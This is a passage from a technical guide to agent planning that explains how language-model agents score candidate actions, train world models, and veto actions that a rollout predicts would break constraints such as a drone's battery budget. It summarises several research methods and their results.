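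An earlier method, from *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), puts the remaining budget in the prompt and asks the model whether to continue or change its plan. Stating the budget may not be enough. In one case in *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), an agent with ten actions for six competition problems first noted the limit, then used all ten on one problem and solved none. In separate trials, four of the other five problems had taken two actions each to solve.

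With access to a model's weights, a builder can score progress without a critic. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare the probability of an action under a model trained by reinforcement learning with its probability under the earlier version, called the reference. This kind of training usually rewards success but penalises moving away from the reference, with a strength β. The best policy under those terms is

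$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

A is the *advantage*, the amount by which the action's value exceeds the state's value. SayCan's language score is weak because it gives a phrase credit just for being a likely continuation, and dividing by the reference probability removes that credit.

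Oh and colleagues used this score to pick one of eight completed runs. Picking a run at random gave an average success rate of 33.1 percent for a small Gemma model and 54.7 percent for a Qwen model. Picking by score raised these rates to 38.8 and 62.1 percent. They tested tool use, shopping and customer service, not robots. The score reflects only what the training rewarded, so it will not fall when a battery is low unless low batteries affected success in training.

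### Training the agent to predict its own outcome

If these methods leave the scores too inaccurate, the builder can train the model. Hathidara's training, whose effect on calibration came up earlier, makes the agent write a confidence c with every action, meaning the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. In each round, the agent attempts four tasks six times each. Every step gets the label Y of its attempt, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the main confidence reward is

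$$r=1-(c-Y)^2.$$

If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb E[r]=1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on c, so the agent does best by stating c = p. A reward with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. For the model that solves a problem 80 percent of the time, the best c is now 0.8, but it was 0.9 under the absolute-difference reward described earlier.

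The training signal for a step combines the outcome and the confidence reward, each measured against the average of the six attempts:

$$A=(Y-\bar Y)+(r-\bar r).$$

Hathidara first used a variant of this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs. The ROC area of the model's confidence rose from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, from 0.578 to 0.722 in TextWorld, a set of text games, and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop. Part of this gain is trivial, because a formula that used only the step number and output length reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, better than the trained confidence in the first two environments. After Hathidara removed what step number and output length explain, the trained confidence still had areas of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so it contained some further information.

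The form of the reward mattered little for ranking. In WebShop, six rewards gave areas under the curve between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping error bars, even though one of them, the absolute difference, isn't a proper scoring rule. These areas measure only how well the scores rank, while the theory of proper scoring rules is about stating the right probability.

Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld. Of all early steps, 20 percent belonged to successful attempts. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share was 49 percent before training and 56 to 66 percent afterwards, depending on the variant. But the agent mainly got better at recognising which *tasks* it would fail. Within a single task, it did not reliably improve at telling successful attempts from failed ones (the ROC area was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards).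 In TextWorld, this within-task measure did improve over the first few steps.

How much this helps the drone depends on what counts as a task. A dispatcher that treats each errand as a task, with the battery charge in the prompt, could learn that long errands on a low battery fail. An agent choosing its next move mid-mission would gain less. In both cases, the training runs must include failures caused by the battery at many charge levels, or the agent cannot learn the limit.

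### Training a scorer on near-identical actions

Predicting success is a roundabout way to detect impossible actions. *CWM*, short for Contrastive World Models, trains a language model to rank a valid action above invalid ones in the same state. The score f(s, a) is the log-probability that the model gives to the text of action a after a description of state s. Each training example has one valid action a⁺ and sixteen invalid ones, a₁⁻ to a₁₆⁻, and the training minimises the InfoNCE loss:

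$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{f(s,a^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(s,a^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{16}e^{f(s,a_i^-)/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.6.$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the valid action if each action's chance grows exponentially with its score. If the valid action leads all sixteen invalid actions by 3 points, the loss is 0.10. If one of the sixteen ties with it, the loss rises to 0.74. A single invalid action with a close score therefore dominates the training, so the choice of invalid actions matters. A second term adds a penalty when the valid action leads the average invalid one by less than 2 points.

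The invalid actions came from logs of ScienceWorld, the text simulation of school science tasks. Some had no effect, such as pushing an object that can't move. The simulation rejected others. The hardest, called *hard negatives*, were sensible actions copied from a different task. Another kind, used only in the test, reversed a correct action by changing one word, such as "heat the water" to "cool the water".

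The comparison model had the same architecture and data but learned to label each action separately as valid or invalid. The table shows how often each model ranked the valid action first.

| Invalid actions in the test | Cases | Untrained model | Separate labels | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by the simulation | 225 | 68.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Copied from another task | 306 | 86.0% | 92.2% | 95.4% |
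| One word changed | 74 | 48.6% | 86.5% | 93.2% |
| All | 605 | 75.0% | 93.6% | 96.0% |

Either kind of training helped a great deal. On the one-word changes, the untrained model did worse than random scores, which got 59.5 percent. The contrastive loss added a modest further gain, which on the one-word changes was five cases (69 correct instead of 64). Even if the contrastive model got right every case that the other trained model did, that difference would fall just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.06).

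The two categories that improved also mix impossible actions with possible ones that don't serve the task. For example, an agent whose task is to heat water can usually cool it instead. On the actions that the simulation rejected, the contrastive loss gave no improvement over ordinary training.

In a second experiment, the models ranked all the actions that the simulation allowed at each step, including the one an expert took. The contrastive model ranked the expert's action in its top ten in 60 percent of steps on familiar kinds of task and 50 percent on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar tasks, the model trained with separate labels ranked the expert's action first in 19.3 percent of steps, compared with 15.3 percent for the contrastive model. An agent that kept only the top ten actions would often discard the expert's, although another action might have worked. No one has yet tested the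 scorer in a complete agent.

As with the Bradley-Terry model, this loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the scores can't show that every candidate is impossible. The separately trained labels are a better choice when a builder needs to detect that case.

The contrastive world model takes a state and an action and returns one number. It doesn't predict the next state, so despite its name it isn't a world model in the sense used here. To score a second action, it needs a description of the world after the first, which another component has to supply.

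### Setting a threshold for discarding actions

After choosing a scorer, the builder has to decide how far an action's score may fall below the top score before the agent discards the action. A fixed rule such as "keep the best two" can discard the only action that works. Qian and colleagues give an example from Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, a model rated three first moves at 82, 80 and 76. Only the move rated 76 leads to a solution: 8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 7 − 1 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

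The PAC-CF method sets the threshold from past mistakes. The builder runs the existing search on a set of calibration tasks without the new pruning rule, records all the scores, and then uses a verifier to find which candidates led to a solution. For each decision with at least one such candidate, the program subtracts the highest score among those candidates from the top score at that decision. The largest difference in a task is that task's C.

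With n calibration tasks and a target reliability Q, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these figures:

$$k=\lceil (n+1)\,Q\rceil,\qquad \hat\tau=C_{(k)}.$$

Qian and colleagues used 60 tasks and a target of 95 percent, so k is 58. If a new task comes from the same source as the others, its figure is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined order, so the chance that the figure is no larger than the threshold is at least 58/61, or 95.1 percent. When the figure is no larger than the threshold, discarding only candidates that trail by more than the threshold leaves at least one valid candidate at every such decision.

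The guarantee assumes that the new task resembles the calibration tasks, that the verifier's labels are right, and that the original search met at least one decision with a valid candidate. It covers only the path the original search would have taken, and discarding candidates can send the search down a different one. This step comes last because a new scorer, search program or type of task requires a new calibration.

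The gains were small. Averaged across three task types and five search programs, the method cut requests to the model by 6 to 9 percent. Task performance rose by 1.09 points with a limit of 100 requests per task, and by 0.19 points with a limit of 500, which could be chance. For Game24, the thresholds ranged from 20 to 50 points. Valid moves could score so far below the top candidate that the rule discarded only 5 to 13 percent of candidates in the four search programs with usable records.

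It matters more for the drone that the guarantee protects valid actions but doesn't ensure that impossible ones are removed. The highest-scoring action always stays, even if it is impossible. If all ten candidates score 0.9, every gap from the top score is zero and all ten stay. The farm errand scores 0.01 below the clinic errand, so any threshold above 0.01 keeps it.

### A plan that runs out at step six

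Suppose a scorer judges single steps perfectly. A drone leaves the depot with a full battery to make five deliveries and fly home.

| Step | Flight | Charge used | Charge left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To the clinic | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | To the workshop | 19% | 69% |
| 3 | To the school | 15% | 54% |
| 4 | To the farm | 21% | 33% |
| 5 | To the pharmacy | 14% | 19% |
| 6 | Home | 22% | −3% |

If the planner runs the scorer on each flight while the drone is at the depot, all six pass, because the battery is full and no flight needs more than 22 percent of it. Combining the scores doesn't help. If each is 0.98, their minimum is 0.98 and their product is 0.89, and both stay the same if the last flight uses only 18 percent, even though the drone would then get home.

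Asking the scorer again before each take-off gives correct answers too late. It rightly approves the first five flights and rejects the sixth when the drone is at the pharmacy with 19 percent charge. This method lacks the subtraction that turns the charge before one flight into the charge before the next. Adding it creates a rollout whose world model is one line of arithmetic.

Language models make similar mistakes when they write whole plans. In *DeepPlanning* (2026), models met most of a trip's requirements, but a single failure, such as going over budget, made the plan invalid. The best model tested produced a fully correct travel plan in 35 percent of cases.

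### When simulation is worth its cost

Builders should first establish what the constraint depends on. If the current state is enough to rule out an action, as when a gripper is full, they should write a rule that blocks it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues give designers the same advice. If nobody can write the rule but the logs contain enough failures, a trained scorer is a reasonable substitute, provided it passes paired tests in which only the constraint changes. Scoring the last step's progress is enough when the agent can see the result immediately and easily undo a mistake.

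The builder should simulate when feasibility depends on a total over several steps, or on a state that the agent has yet to reach. For a battery or a bank balance, the simulation may be a few subtractions, and there is no reason to leave it out. When it is expensive, the builder can compare costs. Let q be the share of chosen actions that are still impossible after the cheaper repairs, d the share of these that a simulation would catch, and L the loss from attempting one. Let f be the share of possible actions that it would wrongly reject, ℓ the loss from each such rejection, and c the cost of running it. Simulation pays if

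$$q\,d\,L>c+(1-q)\,f\,\ell.$$

Suppose one chosen errand in 200 would lose a drone worth $10,000, and the simulation catches 80 percent of these errands, saving an average of $40 per decision. If it also rejects 5 percent of good errands, at a cost of $20 each, the net saving is about $39, so the simulation is worth running if it costs less than that per decision. For an agent that searches the web at half a cent a query, even a perfect check could save no more than half a cent per query, and it is usually simpler to run the search.

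## Choosing and building the model that predicts outcomes

A builder who decides to simulate can get a world model in several ways. They differ in what the builder has to supply, which predictions are reliable and how much computation each prediction takes.

| World model | What the builder needs | What it predicts well | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring language model itself | A prompt | Effects the model already takes into account | One extra piece of generated text |
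| A language model trained on transitions | Tens of thousands of recorded steps | Effects that follow from what the agent has seen | One piece of text from a small model |
| A program written by a language model | The rules in words | Whatever the rules cover, if the program is right | Less than a tenth of a millisecond |
| Physics equations plus a learned correction | The equations and many example motions | Movement over a minute or so | One numerical step and a small network |
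| A learned latent model | Many episodes of practice | The long-run value of familiar actions | One pass through a network |
| Layers of rules, logs and guesses | Rules for some actions, logs for others | Actions that have rules | A lookup, or generated text for an unknown action |

### The language model simulates its own actions

The easiest option to build is a prompt that asks the scoring model to predict what each action will do. Chen and Chen tested how much this helps. At each of 1,590 decisions in ALFWorld, the text-based household environment, three open models rated four candidate actions, one of which was impossible. Between conditions, the rating prompt differed only in a short note beside each candidate.

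The note could contain the model's own prediction, the true next observation obtained by running the action in the simulation, or a placebo, such as neutral text of the same length or a prediction for another candidate. The table shows how often each model rated the best action highest.

| Note beside each candidate | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
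| Neutral text | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Purpose of the action | 69.6% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| Model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Own predictions, swapped between candidates | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| True outcome, with success and failure reversed | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
| True outcome, with newly revealed objects hidden | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| True outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

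True observations raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, and misleading notes lowered it, so the models used the notes' content. But the models' own predictions changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, about as little as neutral text did.

Self-simulation didn't reduce impossible choices either. Llama chose the impossible action in 20.7 percent of decisions without a note, 20.8 percent with its own predictions and 10.3 percent with true observations. The shares were 3.7, 3.9 and 0.7 percent for Qwen, and 2.6, 2.8 and 0.7 percent for Gemma.

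Llama's predictions were no help because it predicted success for 86 percent of the impossible actions. Its scores didn't separate possible from impossible actions at all (an ROC area of 0.50), and its predictions barely did (0.57). Qwen and Gemma predicted success for only about a quarter of the impossible actions, but they caught failures more often when the warning wasn't needed. They predicted failure more than 80 percent of the time when the model had already ranked the impossible action last, and about 62 percent of the time otherwise.

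Llama's accuracy rose by 5 points and its share of impossible choices fell to 12.5 percent when its notes included predictions from Qwen, a better-informed model. Llama's predictions lowered the accuracy of both larger models.

Chen and Chen also had each model state whether an action's preconditions held before predicting its result. Accuracy improved only for Qwen, by 1.3 points, but the share of impossible choices fell for all three models, to 17.5, 2.1 and 1.5 percent. A note that gave only the verdict lowered the share further, to 15.2, 1.3 and 0.5 percent, though Gemma's accuracy fell by 2.3 points. In the household, an impossible action wastes one step, so the reduction in impossible choices doesn't justify Gemma's loss of accuracy. It could if an impossible action might mean losing a drone.

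When playing whole games, Qwen succeeded more often with its own predictions than without them, even though most of what it predicted was wrong. It succeeded in 81.3 percent of 134 games when it rated actions alone, 90.3 percent with its own predictions and 88.8 percent with true observations. When it followed a prediction that the object it needed was in a place it hadn't visited, the object was there only 32 percent of the time, though that was still twice the rate for first visits without predictions.

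Chen and Chen argue that a prediction helps because it restates, next to each action, what the agent already knows about it. Late in a game, a scorer given only the action "go to shelf 3" must search a long history for what the agent saw there. Two further tests support this explanation. Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each destination, without predicting anything, raised success to 87.3 percent. Swapping the predictions between candidate actions lowered success to 76.1 percent.

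The result for Gemma is weaker. Using its own predictions raised its success rate from 70.9 to 76.9 percent, but it reached 77.6 percent when it skipped the rating step and took its most likely action, so the predictions only made up for the drop caused by rating.

This explanation also fits the robot-cooking test, where self-simulation greatly improved GPT-5.4's plans. Without it, the model had to keep track of a changing kitchen over many steps without a written record. Self-simulation might help a drone's scorer in the same way if the battery reading is far back in the log. But an ordinary program can copy that reading next to each errand, which takes less compute than a prediction and can't introduce an optimistic error.

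A model can also revise its predictions after seeing what happens. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldMind, a system that does this without any training. The agent writes an action together with a prediction of its result. After the action, a language model compares the prediction with the outcome. If the two contradict each other, it works out the cause and stores a rule, such as that the agent must walk to a shelf before putting anything on it. WorldMind also stores short workflows from successful runs. It then finds the stored entries most similar to the current goal and adds them to the prompt, which takes about 0.003 seconds per step.

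With GPT-4.1-mini, success rose from 41.2 to 49.2 percent on one household benchmark and from 41.6 to 50.8 percent on another. The gains for the older GPT-3.5-turbo were 3.6 and 5.2 points. Ren and colleagues found that workflows alone gave a higher success rate than rules alone in all four combinations of model and benchmark, yet they credit the rules with more of the improvement. In one combination, rules alone lowered the success rate from 44.4 to 42.4 percent.

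The rules may still have reduced impossible actions. On the second benchmark, failures from invalid actions fell from 105 to 67 with GPT-3.5-turbo, while runs that ran out of time rose from 4 to 30. Many agents avoided the fatal mistake but still did not finish the task. The comparison step also seems essential. Without it, the agent's score for partial progress fell from 58.9 to 33.9, below the 45.0 it scored with no stored experience.

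WorldMind learns a limit by exceeding it, so a drone would have to learn its battery limit in a simulator. The agent also predicts the result of only the action it has just written, so nothing screens the alternatives. Ren and colleagues say WorldMind should not serve as a safety layer on its own.

### A language model trained on recorded transitions

Training a model on real transitions can give it knowledge that the scorer lacks. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the next observation in ALFWorld from the history and an action. Their first experiment used about 48,000 transitions, 44 percent of them from actions that the agent had proposed but not chosen. Those transitions matter because a log of chosen actions contains little information about the alternatives.

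A second network, called a critic, supplied the values. It had learned from the agent's past games to estimate V(s), the chance that the agent will succeed from state s. The value of a candidate action a is the critic's estimate for the state that the world model predicts will follow:

$$\hat q(a)=V\bigl(\hat s_{t+1}(a)\bigr).$$

The critic matters because the amount of text that changes is a poor measure of progress. Opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of useless objects, while heating a mug produces only one short sentence but may complete a necessary step.

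At each step, the agent proposed four actions and executed the one with the highest value. It succeeded in 66.4 percent of games, compared with 56.9 percent when it took the most common of the four proposals. The success rate was 70.4 percent with true next states and 61.7 percent with an untrained world model. Some of the gain therefore came from the critic, whose training on real successes and failures gave it information that a self-scoring model lacks.

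The trained model's predictions were exact for 99.7 percent of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26 percent of those that revealed new objects. Similarly, a drone's model can use the present state to predict the charge left after a flight of known length in calm air, but not the wind over the farm.

Gao and colleagues examined 195 pairs of actions with different estimated chances of success. The critic's values for the two actions were often almost equal, with a median gap of 0.008, and it ranked only 57 percent of the pairs correctly. Among the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps, it ranked 71 percent correctly. In 12 pairs, one action led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly. It was therefore much better at spotting decisive mistakes than at making fine distinctions.

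Gao and colleagues then used these comparisons to train the agent. Their method, WM-PPO, adds a signal to PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. For each of the four proposals k, the signal is

$$A_k=w\,(z_k-\bar z),$$

where z_k is 1 if the proposal is the action with the highest value and 0 otherwise, and z̄ is the average of the four. If one proposal in four is the preferred action, it gets +0.75w and the others get −0.25w each.

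The weight w depends on how reliable earlier comparisons were. During training, the agent returns to some states and tries a different action, which gives pairs of real outcomes from the same point. A pair counts +1 if the preferred action succeeded and the other failed, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if both ended the same way. With n such pairs and an average of g,

$$w=\min\!\left(1,\;\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{n}{n+40}\cdot\frac{g}{0.05}\right)\right).$$

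For example, 60 pairs and an average of 0.04 give w = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The method calculates w separately for small, medium and large gaps in value. It sets w to zero when there are fewer than 20 pairs, so a comparison that hasn't predicted real outcomes has no influence.

With about the same number of real steps, the method reached a success rate of 87.5 percent in ALFWorld, compared with 63.5 percent for ordinary PPO, and 52.9 percent in ScienceWorld, compared with 39.3 percent. It used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours. Where real steps are easy to collect, training ordinary PPO for longer is an alternative. With about 50 percent more steps, ordinary PPO reached 83.1 percent in ALFWorld, but in ScienceWorld it reached only 43.8 percent with a larger step budget.

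In one ScienceWorld task, the method detected a hidden dead end like the one in the farm errand. The agent must focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. It can focus on air without getting an error, but it can't move air into a box. Critics from three training runs estimated a 3 to 34 percent chance of success after the agent focused on air, compared with 54 to 80 percent after it walked into the hallway. When the agent actually continued from each state, it succeeded in none of 24 attempts after focusing on air and in 19 of 24 after walking into the hallway.

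The world model needs continual retraining as the agent's behaviour changes. When Gao and colleagues froze it in a simpler version of the method, ScienceWorld success was 38.7 percent instead of 47.2 percent, though they ran the frozen version only once. The finished agent keeps the improved behaviour it learned in training but acts without the world model, which makes it fast but leaves no check that could block an action.

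### A program written by a language model

If the builder can state the rules in words, a language model can turn them into a program once, and the program then makes every prediction. For the drone, the whole program might be

$$e'=e-d\,(2+0.4\,m),$$

where e is the charge in percent, d the distance in kilometres and m the load in kilograms. With a 1-kilogram parcel and a farm 10 kilometres away, the flight out uses 24 percent and the flight home 20 percent, which are the figures from the earlier example.

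*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tested how such programs affect planning in a simulated software project, where the agent ships features while technical debt and bugs build up. The score after 12 steps was the number of features shipped, minus the bugs and half the debt. A planner that looked three steps ahead with the program scored 7.5, the same as a planner that used the environment's true rules. A rule of thumb with no model scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8.

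A planner that looked ahead using a language model's unchecked predictions scored 0.0, which was worse than using no planner, because its search favored actions that the prediction errors made look good. Planning one episode this way took 86 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds using the program, which can simulate about 15,000 steps per second.

The comparison used only one environment and a small, old language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the model's failure may be technical, because its planner looked only two steps ahead to limit computation and the software treated unreadable replies as "nothing changes". A current model would probably predict such simple rules better, but each prediction would still take far longer than running a line of code.

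A program can be "verified" in the title's sense and still predict the environment wrongly. The software accepts a program if it has the right form, runs safely and keeps certain stated conditions true on a set of test cases. A second model can then review it. None of these checks compares the program with the environment. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, although none reproduced all the rules. A drone program that left out the parcel's weight would pass a test that charge never rises in flight. It would then predict that the farm trip uses exactly 40 percent, which is all the charge the drone has.

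In another experiment, Schwoebel and colleagues gave the language model recorded steps instead of written rules and asked it to infer the program. These programs were right on 43 percent of test cases, compared with 100 percent for programs based on written rules. A model with 30 billion parameters did no better. The records came from random actions, which rarely built up enough debt to show how debt causes bugs, so no programmer could have inferred that rule from them.

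Choosing informative actions can help an agent work out which model is right. Schwoebel and colleagues listed 108 possible versions of the rules and had an agent pick whichever action would best tell the remaining versions apart. It found the right version after 11.2 steps on average. With random actions, it took 14.7 steps and never found the right version in two of the five cases. A drone operator should likewise fly some tests with heavy loads and strong headwinds, because a log of easy flights can't show their effects.

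Long lists of interacting rules are another obstacle. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote a single program for four interacting rules that was right on every test case, but accuracy fell to 53 percent with eight rules and 15 percent with sixteen. The builder can use a stronger model, or ask for a small program for each part of the system and check each one separately. Schwoebel and colleagues also had the model write the same program several times and looked for disagreements, which exposed every error in 30 programs. However, this check would miss an error if the model misinterpreted an ambiguous sentence the same way every time.

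### Physics equations with a learned correction

Someone modeling a moving vehicle usually knows most, but not all, of its physics. Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot (2026), in *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, combined known equations with a neural network to model two small vehicles that inspect wind farms. One is an underwater robot whose eight thrusters let it move in any direction, and the other is a two-thruster surface boat that can't move sideways.

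A language model reads the mission once and returns a list of manoeuvres, such as forward, turn left and forward again. It leaves open how long each should last, because that depends on drag, currents and the delay before the thrusters respond. The world model predicts the vehicle's state one short step at a time:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=s_t+f(s_t,a_t)+h(s_t,a_t).$$

The state s includes the vehicle's position, direction and speed. The term f is the change that standard equations of marine motion predict, and h is the network's correction. The equations enforce limits such as maximum thrust and a battery charge that never rises. Since the formula adds the correction afterwards, the prediction can break those limits unless the correction respects them too.

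Training minimises a sum of six terms. Three measure single-step errors in the predicted change, the resulting state and the angles. A fourth measures the error over a 50-step rollout, to penalise drift that single-step errors can miss. Of the other two, one penalises movement when the vehicle should be at rest and the other keeps the correction small. The training set had 500,000 simulated transitions for the underwater robot and 200,000 for the boat.

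The planner then looks for durations that minimise the cost

$$J=d_{\text{goal}}+0.1\,L_{\text{path}}+100\sum_t\phi(p_t),$$

where d_goal is the final distance to the goal, L_path the length of the path and φ a measure of how far inside an obstacle the position p_t is. It is close to 1 deep inside an obstacle, 0.5 at the middle of a side and about 0.007 half a metre outside. This smooth edge lets the planner calculate which small change in timing would move the vehicle away from a turbine.

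The planner searches in three phases. It first scales all the durations by the same factor, trying ten factors between 0.5 and 5 and keeping the best. It then adjusts one duration at a time, by smaller and smaller amounts. Finally, it adjusts all of them together in 15 rounds, following the slope of the objective function. A single factor isn't enough near obstacles, where a short detour may lie between two long straight stretches.

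After each manoeuvre, the vehicle measures its true position and the planner recalculates the remaining durations. The planner rejects the new plan if its total time is less than half that of the old one. For example, if 60 seconds remained and the new plan needs only 25, the world model has probably wrongly predicted an early arrival. On its hardest course, the underwater robot reached the goal in every run with this check and in 10 percent of runs without it.

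Buchholz and colleagues retrained the network on 250,000 transitions from GazeboSim, a separate simulator with currents and slower thrusters, and then tested the plans there. The underwater robot reached every goal without a collision, and its average distance from the goal was 0.58 metres. The boat also avoided every obstacle, but it finished within the required one metre of its goal in only 20 percent of runs, and its average distance was 1.54 metres. When the vehicles followed the language model's plan without the world model, neither reached any goal, and their average distances were 8.5 and 8.8 metres. There have been no tests on real vehicles yet.

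This system adjusts the timing of plans more than it rejects them. The planner always returns the candidate plan with the lowest cost, even if every plan is bad, and a collision adds a large cost but doesn't rule a plan out. The planner can't repair a wrong sequence of manoeuvres. If the language model's plan has the boat going straight when it must turn, no choice of durations will help. The world model tracks the battery, but the cost has no term for energy, so the planner would not penalize a route that emptied it. A builder could add a battery veto by comparing the predicted charge with a limit at every step.

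### A learned latent model with a language model's suggestions

When an environment has neither written rules nor known equations, a network can learn a compressed description of the state, called a *latent state*, and predict how each action changes it. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with a small language model that suggests where to search first.

The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly simulates sequences of actions and spends more effort on those that look promising. A starting probability for each action, called a prior, guides the search. At the agent's real state z, PriorZero mixes two priors:

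$$P(a\mid z)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{WM}}(a\mid z)+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid \text{text}),\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

Here π_WM is the world model's preference, and π_LLM is the language model's preference after it reads the recent history. At simulated states deeper in the search, the planner uses only π_WM because those states are lists of numbers, with no text for a language model to read.

Mixing the two models' action probabilities helped in one game where the agent kept walking north into a closet and back out. The world model still favoured north, but the language model put most of its probability on going west. If the world model gives north 0.7 and west 0.2, and the language model gives them 0.05 and 0.9, averaging them gives 0.375 for north and 0.55 for west, so the search starts with west.

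Using the language model's action scores as search priors limits the damage from overconfident suggestions. A high prior makes the search try an action early, but whether the search continues to favor that action depends on the rewards the world model predicts.

The two models train in turns. After every 2,000 updates to the world model, the language model gets 200 updates that reward choices to which the world model assigns high values. When Xiong and colleagues trained both models from the start, performance collapsed in Zork1, a long text adventure, probably because the language model learned from values that were still noise. When they never updated the language model, the agent improved early and then stopped improving.

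In four text adventures, PriorZero learned faster or ended with a higher score than UniZero, which uses the same kind of world model but no language model. PriorZero's final return averaged 0.82 over 18 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, compared with 0.79 for UniZero. Most of this small difference came from a few levels, including one where UniZero learned nothing and PriorZero scored 0.96.

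The text adventures can't show whether the system rejects impossible actions, because the game supplied a list of valid actions at every step and the agent chose only from that list. A latent state also makes it awkward to enforce a budget, because none of its numbers is labelled as the battery charge. The builder would have to train an extra output to predict the charge and test that output separately.

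### Layers of rules, logs and guesses

Real systems often have exact rules for some actions and only records, or nothing, for others. Williams and Nowicki (2026), in *GATS*, handle this with three layers. The first holds each action's preconditions and effects, and its predictions have a confidence of 1. The second looks through past runs for the most frequent effect of the action. If the logs contain n uses of it, the confidence is

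$$p=\min\!\left(\frac{n}{10},\,1\right).$$

The last layer asks a language model, gives its answer a fixed confidence of 0.5 and saves the answer for later. The planner uses the first layer whose confidence is high enough, so it calls the language model only for actions that no earlier layer covers.

The search lowers the value of uncertain predictions:

$$v=p\cdot\frac{10}{D+1}-\lambda(1-p).$$

D is the number of steps from the predicted state to the goal, and λ sets the penalty for uncertainty. If the goal can't be reached, the fraction is zero. With λ = 1, an action scores 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 if a language model's uncertain prediction puts it one step from the goal. An action scores 2.5 if its result, calculated from the rules, is three steps from the goal, so the planner selects the longer but certain route.

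Williams and Nowicki tested the planner on 100 artificial tasks with dead ends and resources that the agent could waste. It solved all of them without calling a language model. LATS, a tree search in which a language model proposes and rates the actions, solved 92 percent with 37 calls per task. ReAct, which asks a language model for one action at a time, solved 64 percent.

Williams and Nowicki acknowledge that GATS had an advantage in the comparison. They gave it the exact rules of every task, while the Llama 3.2 model behind the other two methods had to guess what actions would do. Every prediction came from the rules, so the main test never used the lower layers or the penalty for uncertainty. GATS still solved every task without the rule layer, but its logs came from the same kind of task. Williams and Nowicki project, but did not measure, that in an open environment rules would cover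 about 60 percent of predictions, logs 30 percent and the language model 10 percent.

The log layer counts past uses of an action without considering the state, including how much battery charge remains. Ten successful farm trips with a full battery would therefore give full confidence in an eleventh at 40 percent charge. The confidence also doesn't account for conflicting outcomes, so six successes and four crashes count as ten uses and give a confidence of 1. A builder could fix both problems by grouping the records by charge, load and wind, and by lowering the confidence when the outcomes differ.

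When an action's precondition fails, the rule layer returns a confidence of 0. The planner would treat this as "no answer" and query the next layer, which might predict success. GATS avoids this problem by removing actions with unmet preconditions before the search begins. Another planner that uses these layers needs the same filter, or separate return values for "impossible" and "unknown".

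## Running the rollouts and deciding what to veto

A single rollout shows one possible flight. Another may use more charge because the wind is stronger or the battery is older. An agent therefore needs to simulate each action several times, estimate how often it would break a limit, and reject it if the risk is too high.

### The procedure

At each decision, the agent's control program works through these steps:

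1. Ask the language model for several candidate actions and a score for each.
2. Remove every candidate whose preconditions are false in the current state.
3. Simulate each remaining candidate several times, up to the end of the mission. In each rollout, draw new values for whatever is uncertain, such as the wind and the condition of the battery.
4. Test every hard constraint after each simulated step. If one fails, record a violation and end that rollout.
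5. Estimate the candidate's chance of a violation from the share of rollouts that had one.
6. Veto the candidate unless the rollouts give good evidence that this chance is below a set limit.
7. Execute the surviving candidate with the highest score, then observe the new state and start again.
8. If no candidate survives, tell the language model why each one failed and ask for new ones. After a fixed number of requests, take a safe fallback action.

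The program counts violations per rollout because small risks add up over a plan. If each of five flights has an independent 3 percent chance of breaking a limit, every flight passes a 10 percent test on its own. The whole plan fails the test because the chance that at least one flight breaks a limit is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent.

Some uncertain quantities stay the same throughout a mission, and the program should draw them only once per rollout. A worn battery, for example, raises consumption on both the outward and return flights. Suppose the charge used on each flight has a standard deviation of 3 units. The standard deviation of the total is 4.2 units if the two errors are independent, but 6 if they have the same cause. For a drone with 12 units to spare, the chance of running over is 0.2 percent with independent errors and 2.3 percent with a shared cause.

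The program doesn't always have to simulate every candidate. Since it ranks the survivors by their original scores, it can simulate candidates from the highest score down and stop as soon as one passes. The joint check in the RoboColiseum robot tests had the same effect.

The program should check the fallback too. A drone at the depot can safely stay there, but a drone in the air needs enough charge to reach a landing site, so the program should also veto any action that would leave no landing site within reach.

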